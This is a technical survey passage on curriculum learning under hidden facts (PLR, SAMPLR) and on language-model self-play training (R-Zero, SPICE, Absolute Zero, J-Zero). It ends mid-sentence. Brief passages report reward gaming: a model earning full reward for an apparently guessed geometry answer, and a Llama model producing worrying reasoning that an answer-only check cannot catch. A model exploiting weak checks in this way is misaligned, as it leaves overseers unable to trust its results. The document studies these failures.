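Suppose 5% of roads are icy in use and 50% in practice. An icy road looks shiny 60% of the time and a dry one 20% of the time. The chance that a shiny road is icy is then

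In use: (0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 14%

In practice: (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%

If the car loses 2 points for slowing down and 10 for hitting ice at normal speed, it should slow down whenever the chance of ice is above 20%. On shiny roads, the chance is above 20% in practice but below it in use, so the car learns to slow down where it should keep going.

Changing the probability of a hidden fact matters only when it changes the best choice. The extra ice would do no harm if a roadside sign always showed whether the road was icy, because the chance of ice would then be either 0% or 100% under both mixes. It would also do no harm on shiny roads if the penalty for slowing down were only 1 point. The car should then slow down whenever the chance of ice is above 10%, which it is under both mixes.

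Practice also has to include every case that occurs in use. If every practice road were icy, training would not teach the car to drive on a dry one, even if signs marked each road as icy or dry.

### Hard cases that the agent can recognize

When the agent can see what makes a case hard, it can learn a separate response for that case. Jiang and colleagues point out that the problem they describe does not arise when the agent can observe its goal. A household robot that knows it has to fold laundry can practice folding far more often than people ask for it without changing the best way to clear a table.

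The policy the robot actually learns may still get worse. If its network lacks the capacity to handle every situation well, training will reduce errors on the cases it practices most at the expense of the others. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar loss in a model that reasons about images and text. After developers switched training to hard problems, the model's reward on those problems kept rising, but its accuracy on normal problems fell significantly. They suspect that strategies for the hard problems conflicted with the reasoning medium ones require.

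How a network is trained can matter as much as the tasks it trains on. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained agents on simulated physics tasks, moving from small scenes to medium ones and back to small ones. An ordinary agent lost much of its gains on a separate set of medium tasks. A second agent was trained with limits on the size of its network's weights, and it predicted future reward as a distribution over many possible values instead of a single number. It kept more of its gains under the same curriculum rule. Obando-Ceron and colleagues could not tell whether the first agent had forgotten the medium tasks, confused them with the small ones or become less able to learn.

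Hard problems can also teach bad habits when the check on success is weak. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that training on some hard problems helped a language model, but training on many others sharply reduced its later performance, sometimes below its starting level. In one example, the model answered a geometry problem with "40" and no reasoning. The answer was correct, so the model received full reward for what may have been a guess.

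Leaving out the problems that a model always solves also has a drawback. The remaining problems need long solutions, and Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shorter but not Worse* that the model then learns to write at length about everything. They kept moderately easy problems in the training set and gave them extra weight. On a set of 30 competition problems, their model matched the baseline's accuracy, and its solutions were nearly half as long. Part of this effect may arise because a model cannot know exactly how hard a problem is before it starts work.

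### Prioritized level replay

Jiang and colleagues studied a curriculum called *prioritized level replay* (PLR). A level is one setup of a simulated environment, such as a racetrack with ice in certain places. PLR keeps a list of levels that seem useful for training. In each episode, it either trains the agent on a level from the list or has the agent try a new random level to test whether it should be added. In the version they used, the agent does not learn from its trials of new levels.

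PLR selects levels with high *regret*, which is the difference between the best reward an agent could get on a level and the reward it does get. An impossible level has no regret, so this rule avoids the problem in the example of the robot with the ball and the slanted table. Because the program usually doesn't know the best possible reward, it estimates regret from how far the agent's results exceed its own predictions.

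These estimates go out of date as the agent learns, so PLR also favors levels that the agent has not played for a while. In the form used for the driving experiment described below, the chance of replaying level i is

(1 − ρ) × S_i / (S_1 + S_2 + …) + ρ × A_i / (A_1 + A_2 + …)

S_i is the level's estimated regret, A_i is the number of episodes since the agent last played it, and ρ sets the balance between them. Suppose three levels have estimated regrets of 6, 3 and 1, and the agent last played them 10, 20 and 70 episodes ago. With ρ = 0.7, the value in the driving experiment, PLR picks them next with probabilities of 25%, 23% and 52%. The level with the least regret is the most likely choice because the agent has gone the longest without playing it.

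### The apple and the banana

Jiang and colleagues first tested PLR in a game where the agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking open the locked doors between them, and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is right in each level, and the agent cannot tell which. Choosing correctly earns a reward of 3 for the apple or 10 for the banana, and choosing wrongly earns nothing. In the real task, the apple is right 70% of the time.

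If the apple is right with probability x, always eating it earns 3x on average, and always eating the banana earns 10(1 − x). The two are equal when x = 10/13, or about 77%.

| How often the apple is right | Average return from the apple | Average return from the banana |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (in use) | 2.10 | 3.00 |
| 77% | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| 85% | 2.55 | 1.50 |

Once the apple is the right choice in more than 77% of practice episodes, the agent scores higher during practice by switching to it. In real use, it then earns 2.1 per episode instead of 3.0. A shift of only seven percentage points in the practice mix is enough to cause this loss. Near the threshold, both policies earn about the same during practice, so the practice score doesn't reveal the loss.

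PLR tends to produce such shifts. While the agent eats bananas, it has regret only on apple levels, so the curriculum shows it more of them. If the agent then switches to apples, it has regret only on banana levels, so the curriculum shows it more of those instead. In theory, the agent and curriculum could reach a balance in which the apple is right 10/13 of the time and the agent eats it in 3/13 of episodes, earning 2.79 in use. But in the experiment, the share of apple levels varied widely throughout training, which made it hard for the agent to settle on either fruit.

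Regret that no policy can remove causes this behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) notes that when an agent cannot observe everything, it may be impossible for any policy to reach zero regret on a mix of levels. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) describes how a curriculum can then get stuck on such levels, much as Baranes and Oudeyer warned, even though the agent could still improve on others.

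Over ten runs of 200 million steps, PLR performed worst of the three methods. Random sampling used the true frequencies but reached an average return of only about 1.0, because the agent had trouble getting through the rooms. In the best method, PLR chose the number of rooms, but the apple stayed the correct fruit in 70% of levels. Its agent learned to eat the banana whenever it reached the fruit. Keeping the true frequency helped less when that frequency was further from 77%, because it then took a larger shift to change the best choice.

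### Two ways to correct the shift

*Naive grounding* means drawing the hidden facts at their true frequency, as in the fruit game, while the curriculum controls everything else. This works well when a hidden fact has no effect until the end of an episode, but it prevents the agent from getting extra practice at rare events. A car that meets ice only as often as real drivers do will have few chances to learn to steer out of a skid.

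Jiang and colleagues therefore propose *Sample-Matched PLR* (SAMPLR). The curriculum chooses the whole situation, including the hidden facts, but SAMPLR computes rewards and next states as if those facts had their true probabilities given what the agent has seen. SAMPLR thus changes the outcomes the agent learns from, unlike *importance weights*, which correct a biased sample by changing how much each attempt counts.

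In the driving experiment, each track has its own ice rate, drawn from a Beta(1, 15) distribution with a mean of about 6%. Suppose PLR has picked a track where 60% of the tiles are icy, and the car has driven on ten tiles, four of them icy. The program updates the distribution to Beta(5, 21), so the expected ice rate for the rest of the track is 5/26, or 19%. This is higher than 6% because four icy tiles are evidence of an icy track, but much lower than the track's actual rate of 60%.

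In each training step, a second simulator copies the car's exact position and motion from the first and redraws the ice on every unvisited tile from the updated distribution. The agent chooses an action, and the second simulator computes the reward and the next state. The agent learns from this *fictitious transition*, and PLR also uses it to score the level. Meanwhile, the first simulator keeps the car on the icy track, so the agent still reaches situations that would be rare in use. It gets plenty of practice at skidding, but because it learns from the redrawn ice, it doesn't learn to expect ice everywhere.

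A theorem about SAMPLR shows that if training finds a policy within some small margin of the best one on the levels with the most regret, the policy is within that margin on every level that can occur in use, however rare. Training at the true frequencies guarantees this only on average. Suppose one day in a hundred is icy, and a policy earns 100 points less than the best policy on icy days but matches it on all others. On average it is only 1 point worse, so training at the true frequencies might stop there. SAMPLR's guarantee, with a margin of 1 point, rules this policy out.

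The guarantee is relative to what the agent could have known at each moment, so the car may still drive worse than one that can see the ice. The proof also assumes that the agent can choose its best action after each history without affecting its choices after other histories. A network that shares its weights across histories can only approximate this.

### Driving on black ice

In the driving experiment, Jiang and colleagues used each method to train ten agents for five million steps each. The agents saw images of the track but not the ice, where they could neither brake nor accelerate. The tests used models of Formula 1 tracks that were longer and more complex than the practice ones. The table shows average returns ± standard errors.

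| Ice rate in the test | Random sampling | PLR | PLR with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rates (about 6% on average) | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |

PLR and PLR with naive grounding differ only in whether the curriculum controls the ice, so they give the best comparison at true ice rates. Taking that control away raised the average return from 543 to 618, a difference of more than three standard errors. PLR also scored below random sampling, but that gap is smaller and could be due to chance.

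SAMPLR did as well as naive grounding at true ice rates and much better at 40% ice. Under the true distribution, only about one track in 2,100 has an ice rate of 40% or more, so an agent trained on that distribution gets almost no practice on such tracks. But even SAMPLR's return fell to about zero at 60% ice, meaning the agent made little progress along the track. Training with SAMPLR also took 42 hours per run, compared with 24 for the other methods.

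Jiang and colleagues warned in their introduction that a curriculum would show the agent too much ice and make it drive too cautiously. In their experiment, however, PLR showed it too little ice, less than either random sampling or naive grounding did. They suggest this happened because regret grows with the available reward, which is higher on ice-free tracks. The experiment is good evidence that letting a curriculum control hidden facts can do harm, but it does not show over-caution. It also shows that a regret-based rule does not necessarily favor the cases where the agent does worst.

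A driving policy can also become overly cautious for a different reason. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) warns that when an adversary can make traffic scenarios as dangerous as possible, the policy may get no useful learning signal and fall back on driving too conservatively.

*Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) gives a clearer example of hidden facts making an agent cautious. In a puzzle game, the agent earns 10 points for pushing a box to its goal when the box is yellow and loses 10 when it is blue. The color only reflects a hidden variable that determines the reward, and that variable is unfavorable three-quarters of the time. If a curriculum makes every box yellow to simplify the game, it changes the color but not the hidden variable. The average reward for pushing a yellow box is then ¼ × 10 − ¾ × 10 = −5 points, so the agent learns never to push.

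In this case the frequency of the hidden variable stayed the same, but the curriculum removed the agent's only clue to its value. PLR and three other curriculum methods failed at the game, but all four succeeded when Li and colleagues stopped them from changing the color.

### Practice without known frequencies or exact resets

SAMPLR requires the true frequencies of the hidden facts and a simulator that can be reset to an exact state. In the driving experiment, Jiang and colleagues supplied both, along with a second simulator that predicted every outcome perfectly. Nobody can restore a real kitchen exactly after each movement of a robot, so a robot that practices there would need a simulation of the kitchen, and errors in the simulation would affect the rewards. Jiang and colleagues suggest learning a model of the environment if exact resets are impossible, and estimating the frequencies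 from samples if they are unknown. They warn that these estimates may be biased, for example about the demographics of an agent's users.

Later methods need less information but are more limited. Li and colleagues' method needs only a diagram of which variables influence which others, with no frequencies. A program uses the diagram to identify features that a curriculum can change without changing which decisions are best. The curriculum must keep the other features unchanged, so unlike SAMPLR, it cannot give the agent extra practice at their rare values.

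Some methods start from a sample of real situations. *DRED* (2024) assumes access to a limited set of levels from the true distribution and generates new ones that resemble them. *GACL* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a teacher program to invent tasks for a simulated robot, but replaces a fixed share of them with reference tasks from the target environment. Without the reference tasks, success fell from 81.9% to 76.4% for a wheeled robot in cluttered spaces and from 79.2% to 74.1% for a four-legged robot on rough ground. These tests did not isolate the effect of hidden facts, so the reference tasks may have helped by keeping the visible parts of the tasks realistic.

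The fruit game shows why mixing in some real cases may not be enough. Suppose a share ε of practice levels are reference levels, where the apple is right 70% of the time, and the curriculum makes the apple right in all the rest. The apple is then right with overall frequency 1 − 0.3ε, which is below 10/13 only if ε is more than about 77%. A less biased curriculum would need fewer reference levels, but its designers would have to know the true frequency to tell how biased it was.

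SAMPLR lets a curriculum over-sample hidden facts and then corrects the outcomes, but it needs a resettable simulator. No work published in 2025 or 2026 appears to do this without one.

### Hidden facts in requests to language models

No published experiment appears to test curriculum-induced covariate shift in language-model agents. But the conditions for it are common, because an agent often has to act without knowing exactly what its user means, and asking too many questions would annoy the user.

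Logged failures are a likely source of this problem. Suppose 80% of users who write 03/04 mean March 4 and the rest mean April 3, with nothing in the request to show which. An agent that always reads it as March 4 is right as often as it can be, but every failure in its log is a case where the user meant April 3. If the agent practices only on those failures, it will learn to read the date as April 3, and its success rate on these requests will fall from 80% to 20%. Practicing on the next night's failures will then move it back toward March 4, much as PLR kept switching between fruits. To avoid this, the agent would also have to practice on requests of the same kind that it handled correctly.

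*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) trains a model to offer several interpretations when a request is unclear. The training mix has three ambiguous requests for every clear one because ambiguous requests are harder and less common in the original data. The clear requests are included to keep the model from finding extra meanings in straightforward requests, but this precaution doesn't show how the mix affects that habit.

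The closest experiment is about unanswerable questions. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on math problems and told them to reply "I don't know" when they did not know the answer. When every training problem had an answer, this reply never earned a reward, and the models almost stopped using it. The researchers then replaced 10% of the problems with versions that another model had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary fact, and rewarded "I don't know" on those.

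| Model | Unanswerable problems refused, ordinary training | Refused, with 10% unanswerable problems | Change in accuracy on AMC23 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | −8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | −7 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | −3 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | −10 points |

The training mix clearly affected when three of the models chose to answer. But a missing fact in a math problem is not truly hidden, since a model can discover that it is missing by working through the problem. Ordinary training also included no unanswerable problems, so it did not meet the condition that practice must cover every case that occurs in use. The accuracy losses on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, were larger than on most of the other tests. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. We cannot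 tell from these tests, because each one contained only answerable questions or only unanswerable ones.

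## What happens when a model trains on its own questions for many rounds

An agent with no logged failures left to work on can write its own practice questions overnight. If it does this every night, each round of training changes the model that writes and answers the next round's questions, so a mistake in one round can carry over into the next. This is one way a small mismatch could grow into drift. Because answers to math problems and factual questions are easy to compare, most experiments on repeated self-practice use them instead of agent tasks.

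### A Challenger and a Solver

In *challenger-solver self-play*, one copy of a model (the Challenger) writes questions and another (the Solver) answers them. Training rewards the Challenger for questions that are hard but solvable, and the Solver for correct answers. As the Solver improves, familiar questions become too easy and earn the Challenger little reward, so it has to write harder ones.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, set up this loop for math without any outside questions or answers. Both roles start from the same model. The Solver answers each problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If a is the share of answers that match the label, the Challenger earns

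1 − 2|a − ½|

minus a penalty when many problems in the same batch have similar wording. Before the penalty, it earns 1 if five of the ten answers match and 0.2 if nine do. After five training steps, the Challenger writes 8,000 new problems. A program keeps those where three to seven answers match the label, and the Solver trains on them for 15 steps, earning a reward whenever its answer matches.

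This reward follows the rule that moderately difficult tasks teach the most, but *a* measures whether answers agree, not whether they are correct. If six answers out of ten agree, *a* is 0.6 whether those six are right or wrong. A problem with two reasonable readings can also split the answers evenly, so the Challenger gets nearly the full reward for a question that teaches the Solver little.

### Why voting fails on weak skills

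Take a question with two possible answers and nine independent votes, each of which is right with probability s. The label is right if at least five votes are, which has the probability

m = the sum, for k from 5 to 9, of C(9, k) × s^k × (1 − s)^(9 − k)

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k votes are right.

Under the earlier formula for pass/fail rewards, training on a correct label moves the model toward right answers by an average amount proportional to s(1 − s). Training on a wrong label moves it away from them by the same amount, so the average effect across all labels is proportional to s(1 − s)(2m − 1).

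| Chance that one vote is right (s) | Chance that the label is right (m) | Average effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.9% | +0.09 |
| 0.6 | 73% | +0.11 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 27% | −0.11 |
| 0.2 | 2% | −0.15 |

Training improves the skill that starts at 60% accuracy and damages the one that starts at 40%. Voting therefore reinforces errors on the skills that most need practice. More votes make this worse. With 99, the label is right 98% of the time for the stronger skill and only 2% of the time for the weaker one.

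As the wrong answer became more common, the Solver would match its own labels more often, so its practice score would rise even as it answered fewer questions correctly.

Most math problems have more than two possible answers, so a right answer with only 40% of the votes can still win. It usually does if the other 60% are scattered over many different mistakes. Huang and colleagues saw this effect on the third round's problems. The previous round's Solver was right in 45% of single attempts, but 63% of the majority-vote labels were right, with GPT-4o's answers as the reference. Voting still fails when the attempts repeat the same mistake, as they would for the agent that always misreads its user's dates.

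### How long R-Zero kept improving

The table shows R-Zero's results for a model with 4 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues checked the labels twice, using different reference models and different samples of problems.

| Round | Average on seven math benchmarks | Labels correct, GPT-4o as reference | Labels correct, Gemini as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | – | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% |
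| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | – | 42% |

The model gained 6.5 points by the third round, 5.5 of them in the first, then lost 2.6 in the fourth. Label accuracy fell steeply according to both checks, though the exact figures are uncertain because neither reference model is always right. The problems were also getting harder. The Solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's problems correctly but only 47% of the third round's.

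Bad labels can't be the only cause of the decline. In the third round, label accuracy was about the same for models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters (51%, 52% and 49%, respectively). Yet the two smaller models each lost about two points on the math benchmarks in that round, while the largest gained 0.6. Huang and colleagues conclude that no single level of label accuracy triggers the decline, and suggest that the models may also be losing variety or amplifying their own biases.

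Huang and colleagues also tried using one model to both write and solve the problems, which would be the simplest arrangement for an idle agent. Label accuracy was lower than with two models in every round, falling from 63% to 34% over four rounds, and the math score declined after the first round. They suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself.

Training on human-labeled data can add to the gains from self-play. After training on a set of labeled math problems, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 49.0 without self-play and 51.3 if it had first done two rounds of self-play. With three rounds it scored only 49.6, even though the third round had raised its score before the labeled training. An 8-billion-parameter model benefited from all three rounds. These differences are small, but they suggest that a model's benchmark score can still be rising when further self-play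 has stopped being useful.

### When the questions lose variety

Over many rounds, wrong labels can build up, the questions can become less varied, and their topics can move away from what people need. Any of these can happen without the others. A model could practice on a thousand correctly labeled versions of one problem, or on a varied and correctly labeled set of problems that none of its users would ask about.

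In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured the variety of wording in R-Zero's questions by counting distinct pairs of adjacent words. The score fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 training steps. It rose again only because the questions had become much longer, and longer text contains more distinct word pairs. The questions also became harder for a fixed model to answer, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to the added length. An agent that monitored only these two measures would have rated its practice as going well.

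Questions with different wording may also need identical equations, as with a puzzle about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that R-Zero's penalty for similar wording kept falling during training while the questions increasingly repeated the same skills, both within a round and from one round to the next. R-Zero compares questions only within a batch, so the Challenger can return to an old kind of problem without penalty.

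R-Diverse, a system by Li and colleagues, uses another language model to turn each question into a short Python program that solves it, with neutral names replacing details such as chickens or cars. R-Diverse then compares the programs with each other and with stored programs from earlier rounds, and penalizes the Challenger for close matches. The Solver also practices on old questions, which make up 30% of its training set.

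With the same 4-billion-parameter model, R-Diverse averaged 50.7 on the math benchmarks after three rounds and 52.6 after five, whereas R-Zero peaked at 49.1. R-Diverse still took its labels from a majority vote, so repetition was probably part of why R-Zero stopped improving, although the old questions in R-Diverse's training set may also have helped R-Diverse.

More variety among math problems doesn't add variety in other subjects, and R-Diverse's last two rounds improved only its math scores. From the third round to the fifth, its math average rose by 1.9 points, while its average on three general reasoning tests slipped from 31.5 to 31.4.

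### Model collapse

In extreme cases, repeated training on a model's own output causes *model collapse*, which Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. When each generation of a model trained on text from the one before, rare material disappeared first, and the output eventually became repetitive or meaningless. Chance alone can start this process. If 1% of requests are of a rare type, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. A model trained only on that sample may never produce that type again, so the next generation can't learn it either.

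Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that collapse depends on throwing the old data away. When they kept the real data and added each generation's output to it, their models did not collapse. In the simple case of linear regression, they proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replace the old, but never exceeds about 1.65 times its first value if the data accumulate.

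Self-play doesn't quite match either case. Each round's questions are mostly new, but a vote or a checker filters the answers, and the model keeps the weights from earlier rounds. Huang and colleagues suggest that a form of collapse may explain R-Zero's decline, but did not test this. R-Diverse accumulates data, but all of it comes from the model. Performance doesn't always decline after a few rounds. R-Diverse improved for five rounds, and the system in *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) improved for ten. However, ten rounds are weak evidence about how an agent would change if it practiced every night for a year.

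### When the topics move

A shift in topics is the hardest of the three changes to detect, because someone has to specify the right mix of topics first. *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from models that answer questions with a search engine and a copy of Wikipedia. Some questions need only one fact, while others, such as where the director of a certain film was born, need several linked facts, or *hops*.

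With the same search tool as Dr. Zero, R-Zero's Challenger tended to produce one-hop questions. The resulting 3-billion-parameter Solver scored 0.389 on Natural Questions, a one-hop test, almost matching Dr. Zero's 0.397. On 2WikiMultihopQA, which requires several hops, it scored only 0.128, compared with 0.291 for Dr. Zero. The same model without this training scored 0.244 on 2WikiMultihopQA with ordinary prompting.

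Dr. Zero prevents this shift by fixing the ratio of one-, two-, three- and four-hop questions at 4:3:2:1. Compared with equal shares, this ratio raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on one-hop tests from 0.460 to 0.477 but lowered its multi-hop average from 0.300 to 0.293. Even a moderate change in the mix can therefore improve results on one kind of question while worsening them on another.

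In Dr. Zero, the label is the Challenger's own answer, and the Challenger's instructions require it to support that answer with passages it has found. Its reward is highest when exactly one of five Solver attempts matches the label, and it gets no reward for difficulty when none or all of them match. This rule could reward a wrongly labeled question as if it were hard. For example, if the Challenger misreads a passage and exactly one Solver attempt makes the same mistake, the Challenger receives the maximum reward. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards reduce incorrect and ambiguous answers but don't eliminate them.

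The scores below are averages over seven tests.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Trained on human-written questions (Search-R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0.304 | 0.319 | 0.326 | 0.327 |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.366 | 0.372 | 0.360 | 0.384 |

Both models improved in the second round. In the third, the smaller model gained another 2.2%, while the larger model's score fell from 0.372 to 0.360. Both improved little or not at all in further rounds.

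The larger model's third-round losses were mostly on two multi-hop tests. Its score fell from 0.347 to 0.319 on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 0.360 to 0.320 on Bamboogle, where the drop amounts to only five of 125 questions. Its score on Natural Questions rose. These results suggest a shift toward simpler questions, but Yue and colleagues also report a fault in how the training program handled text across several search steps, which made the larger model's training less stable and may explain the decline instead. The decline also reverses the pattern in R-Zero, where larger models kept improving for longer.

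### Answers from documents the Solver cannot see

One way to ground self-play is to take the answers from documents, as *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) does. A single model plays both the Challenger and the Solver. The Challenger reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 web documents and writes a question with an answer based on the text. The Solver has to answer without seeing the passage. The Challenger's reward is highest when half of the Solver's eight attempts match the Challenger's answer.

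Early in training, the Challenger used a passage about the solar system to ask for the diameter of the Moon, which the passage states. Later, it used the same passage to ask how far a planet must be from its star for its moon to produce perfect eclipses. The Solver had to work this out by comparing ratios, while the Challenger could check the result against a distance in the text.

SPICE raised scores by an average of 8.9 percentage points in mathematics and 9.8 in general reasoning across four models. It also beat R-Zero and a setup in which a much larger, fixed model wrote the questions. In a controlled test, one 4-billion-parameter model improved from 35.8 to 43.9 with the documents and to 40.7 without them. The documents therefore account for about 3 of the 8 points gained, and self-play without them for the other 5.

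Another test changed which documents the Challenger read. The model's averages before training were about 40 in math and 28 in general reasoning.

| Documents | Math average | General reasoning average |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning only | 44.4 | 37.0 |
| Math only | 53.4 | 29.8 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 |

The choice of documents largely determined what improved. With math documents alone, the model gained 13 points in math but only 2 in general reasoning.

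Liu and colleagues argue that documents prevent the Challenger from inventing facts. This is plausible, but a passage can be wrong, and the Challenger can misread it. The documents also don't supply the questions. The method still builds its tasks from text that people wrote, according to the online overview of *SPICE*, updated in 2026. Web text is a poor guide to what people ask an agent to do. A bookkeeping agent could practice on well-sourced questions about eclipses without getting better at reconciling accounts.

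### Answers from running a program

Code offers a more reliable check. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model writes and solves its own tasks, and Python checks every answer. The model writes a short Python program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model then has to predict the output from the program and input, or find an input that produces a given output. In a third kind of task, it sees some inputs with their outputs and has to write a program that also works on hidden examples.

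The system discards programs that fail to run or use certain risky packages. It also runs each program twice and discards it if the outputs differ, because a program with random results has no single correct answer. These rules make the labels very reliable, but they limit practice to programs that give the same result every time. Real agent tasks often depend on websites that change or people who reply unpredictably.

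Zhao and colleagues tested the models on standard coding and math benchmarks, which differ from the practice tasks. The table shows average scores before and after training for models already specialized in code.

| Parameters | Coding | Math |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |

The models improved more in math, which they had not practiced, than in writing code. They may have learned to reason step by step, which helps with both, but had more room to improve in math. So practice can help even when it differs greatly from the tasks a model faces in deployment.

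Still, reliable labels gave Absolute Zero surprisingly little advantage over R-Zero. When Liu and colleagues trained four models with both methods, Absolute Zero scored higher with three, by 0.2 to 1.4 points, and lower with the fourth, by 0.5. On these tests of math and general reasoning, training on correct answers about programs helped about as much as training on often-wrong answers about math. Label accuracy and choice of topic are separate problems, and both matter.

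Python also checks only the final answer. Zhao and colleagues report that a Llama model trained with their method occasionally wrote chains of reasoning that the researchers found worrying. This check would neither detect nor discourage such reasoning.

### Training the judge as well

Many versions of an email or a travel plan can be acceptable, so neither a vote nor Python can check them. J-Zero, a system by Chu and colleagues, uses a third model as a judge. The Solver learns to write answers that the judge scores highly, and the Challenger looks for tasks on which the Solver scores badly. A fixed judge limits this process because, once the Solver improves enough, the judge can't tell good answers from better ones. J-Zero therefore trains the judge in every round too.

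The judge learns from pairs of answers that the system has already ranked using two assumptions. The first is that the Solver's answer is better than one by the Challenger, which has trained only to write tasks. The second is that an answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts is better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions with Claude Opus 4.8. It rated the Solver's answer better in 88% of pairs in the first round and about 66% later. It rated the assembled answer better in only 21% of pairs in the first round, and this share didn't exceed half until the fourth. So most labels of this second kind were wrong at first. Like majority votes, these labels were least reliable when the model was weakest.

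Despite this, the 4-billion-parameter model improved through all ten rounds. Its average rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tests with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. In the same experiments, R-Zero peaked after two rounds. A version of J-Zero with a fixed judge kept pace for three rounds, then leveled off and finished 1.7 points lower on the checkable tests and 4.4 lower on the open-ended ones.

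Chu and colleagues describe this as learning from zero data, but the judge started as an existing reward model, a model trained on preferences between answers to predict which ones people would like. J-Zero therefore had outside information about what a good answer looks like. It had no comparable information about which tasks people need done, and the Challenger earned more reward for tasks the Solver did badly.

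### A small set of human examples

Yu and colleagues' system, R-Few, influences the choice of topics more directly. Before writing each question, the Challenger sees up to five examples chosen at random from a small set of human questions. The set contains about 2,300 or 11,600 examples, which is 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000. The Solver trains on a mixture of the human examples and the Challenger's questions. The human examples come with correct answers, but the Challenger's questions still get their labels from a majority vote.

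R-Few's questions stayed stable in variety and length, while R-Zero's did not. Yu and colleagues also compared average scores on nine tests of math and general reasoning. They took the results for SPICE and Absolute Zero from Liu and colleagues' paper, so small differences in score may reflect the test setup.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
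| Absolute Zero | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner, all human examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Adding a few thousand examples raised R-Zero's result by about 1.5 points for both models. With 5% of the examples, the larger model slightly outscored a model trained on the full collection, but the smaller model still scored well below that level.

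In another experiment, Yu and colleagues drew the human examples from one subject at a time. Each subject's examples tended to help most with test questions in that subject, although math examples helped across subjects. This suggests that designers could tie self-play to a particular deployment by replacing the general examples with requests from the agent's own users. Documents, Python and general math problems can't provide that connection.

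Yu and colleagues did not test R-Few with logged requests. An agent that receives 20 requests a day would need almost four months to collect 2,300, and someone would have to supply correct answers for the Solver to train on. R-Few also filters the human questions by difficulty, so the practice mix would still differ from p.

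## Storing the results of practice without losing other skills

An agent that practices overnight can store what it learns by changing its network's weights, editing a library of skills, or writing notes to read in later sessions. The choice affects how many other tasks a bad lesson can harm and how easily someone can remove that lesson.

| Place | What persists | How to undo a bad change | How it can harm unrelated tasks |
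|---|---|---|---|
| Network weights | Many small numerical changes | Restore a saved copy, losing everything learned since, or remove a separate adapter | Different tasks use the same weights |
| Skill library | Programs or written procedures | Restore an earlier version | Other skills may depend on the changed one, and a long list makes it harder to choose |
| Notes | Facts, rules and plans in text | Edit, delete or restore the note | A false note can mislead every session that reads it |

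When a robot practices folding laundry, the resulting weight changes may also affect how it clears tables, whereas a note about folding has no effect on that job unless the robot reads it. People can also read a note or a program and find mistakes in it, but they can rarely do this with weight changes.

### Why practicing one skill can damage another

Whether practice on a new skill causes catastrophic forgetting depends on how the old and new skills use the weights they share. Let L_A be a network's error on an old skill and L_B its error on a new one. The *gradients* g_A and g_B list how fast each error rises as each weight increases. One training step on the new skill changes the weights by −ηg_B, where η is the step size. If the step is small,

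change in L_A ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

The product g_A · g_B multiplies the two lists weight by weight and adds up the results. Practicing the new skill also improves the old one when this sum is positive, and makes it worse when the sum is negative.

Suppose a network has only two weights, with gradients g_A = (1, 2) for the old skill and g_B = (3, −2) for the new one. Their dot product is 3 − 4 = −1, so a training step of size η on the new skill raises the error on the old skill by about η and lowers the error on the new one by about 13η. The damage is small compared with the gain, but a night of training may contain thousands of steps, and practising the new skill does not correct the damage.

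One remedy is to mix in old tasks, as R-Diverse does with questions from earlier rounds. Another is *elastic weight consolidation*, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. It makes important weights harder to change by minimizing

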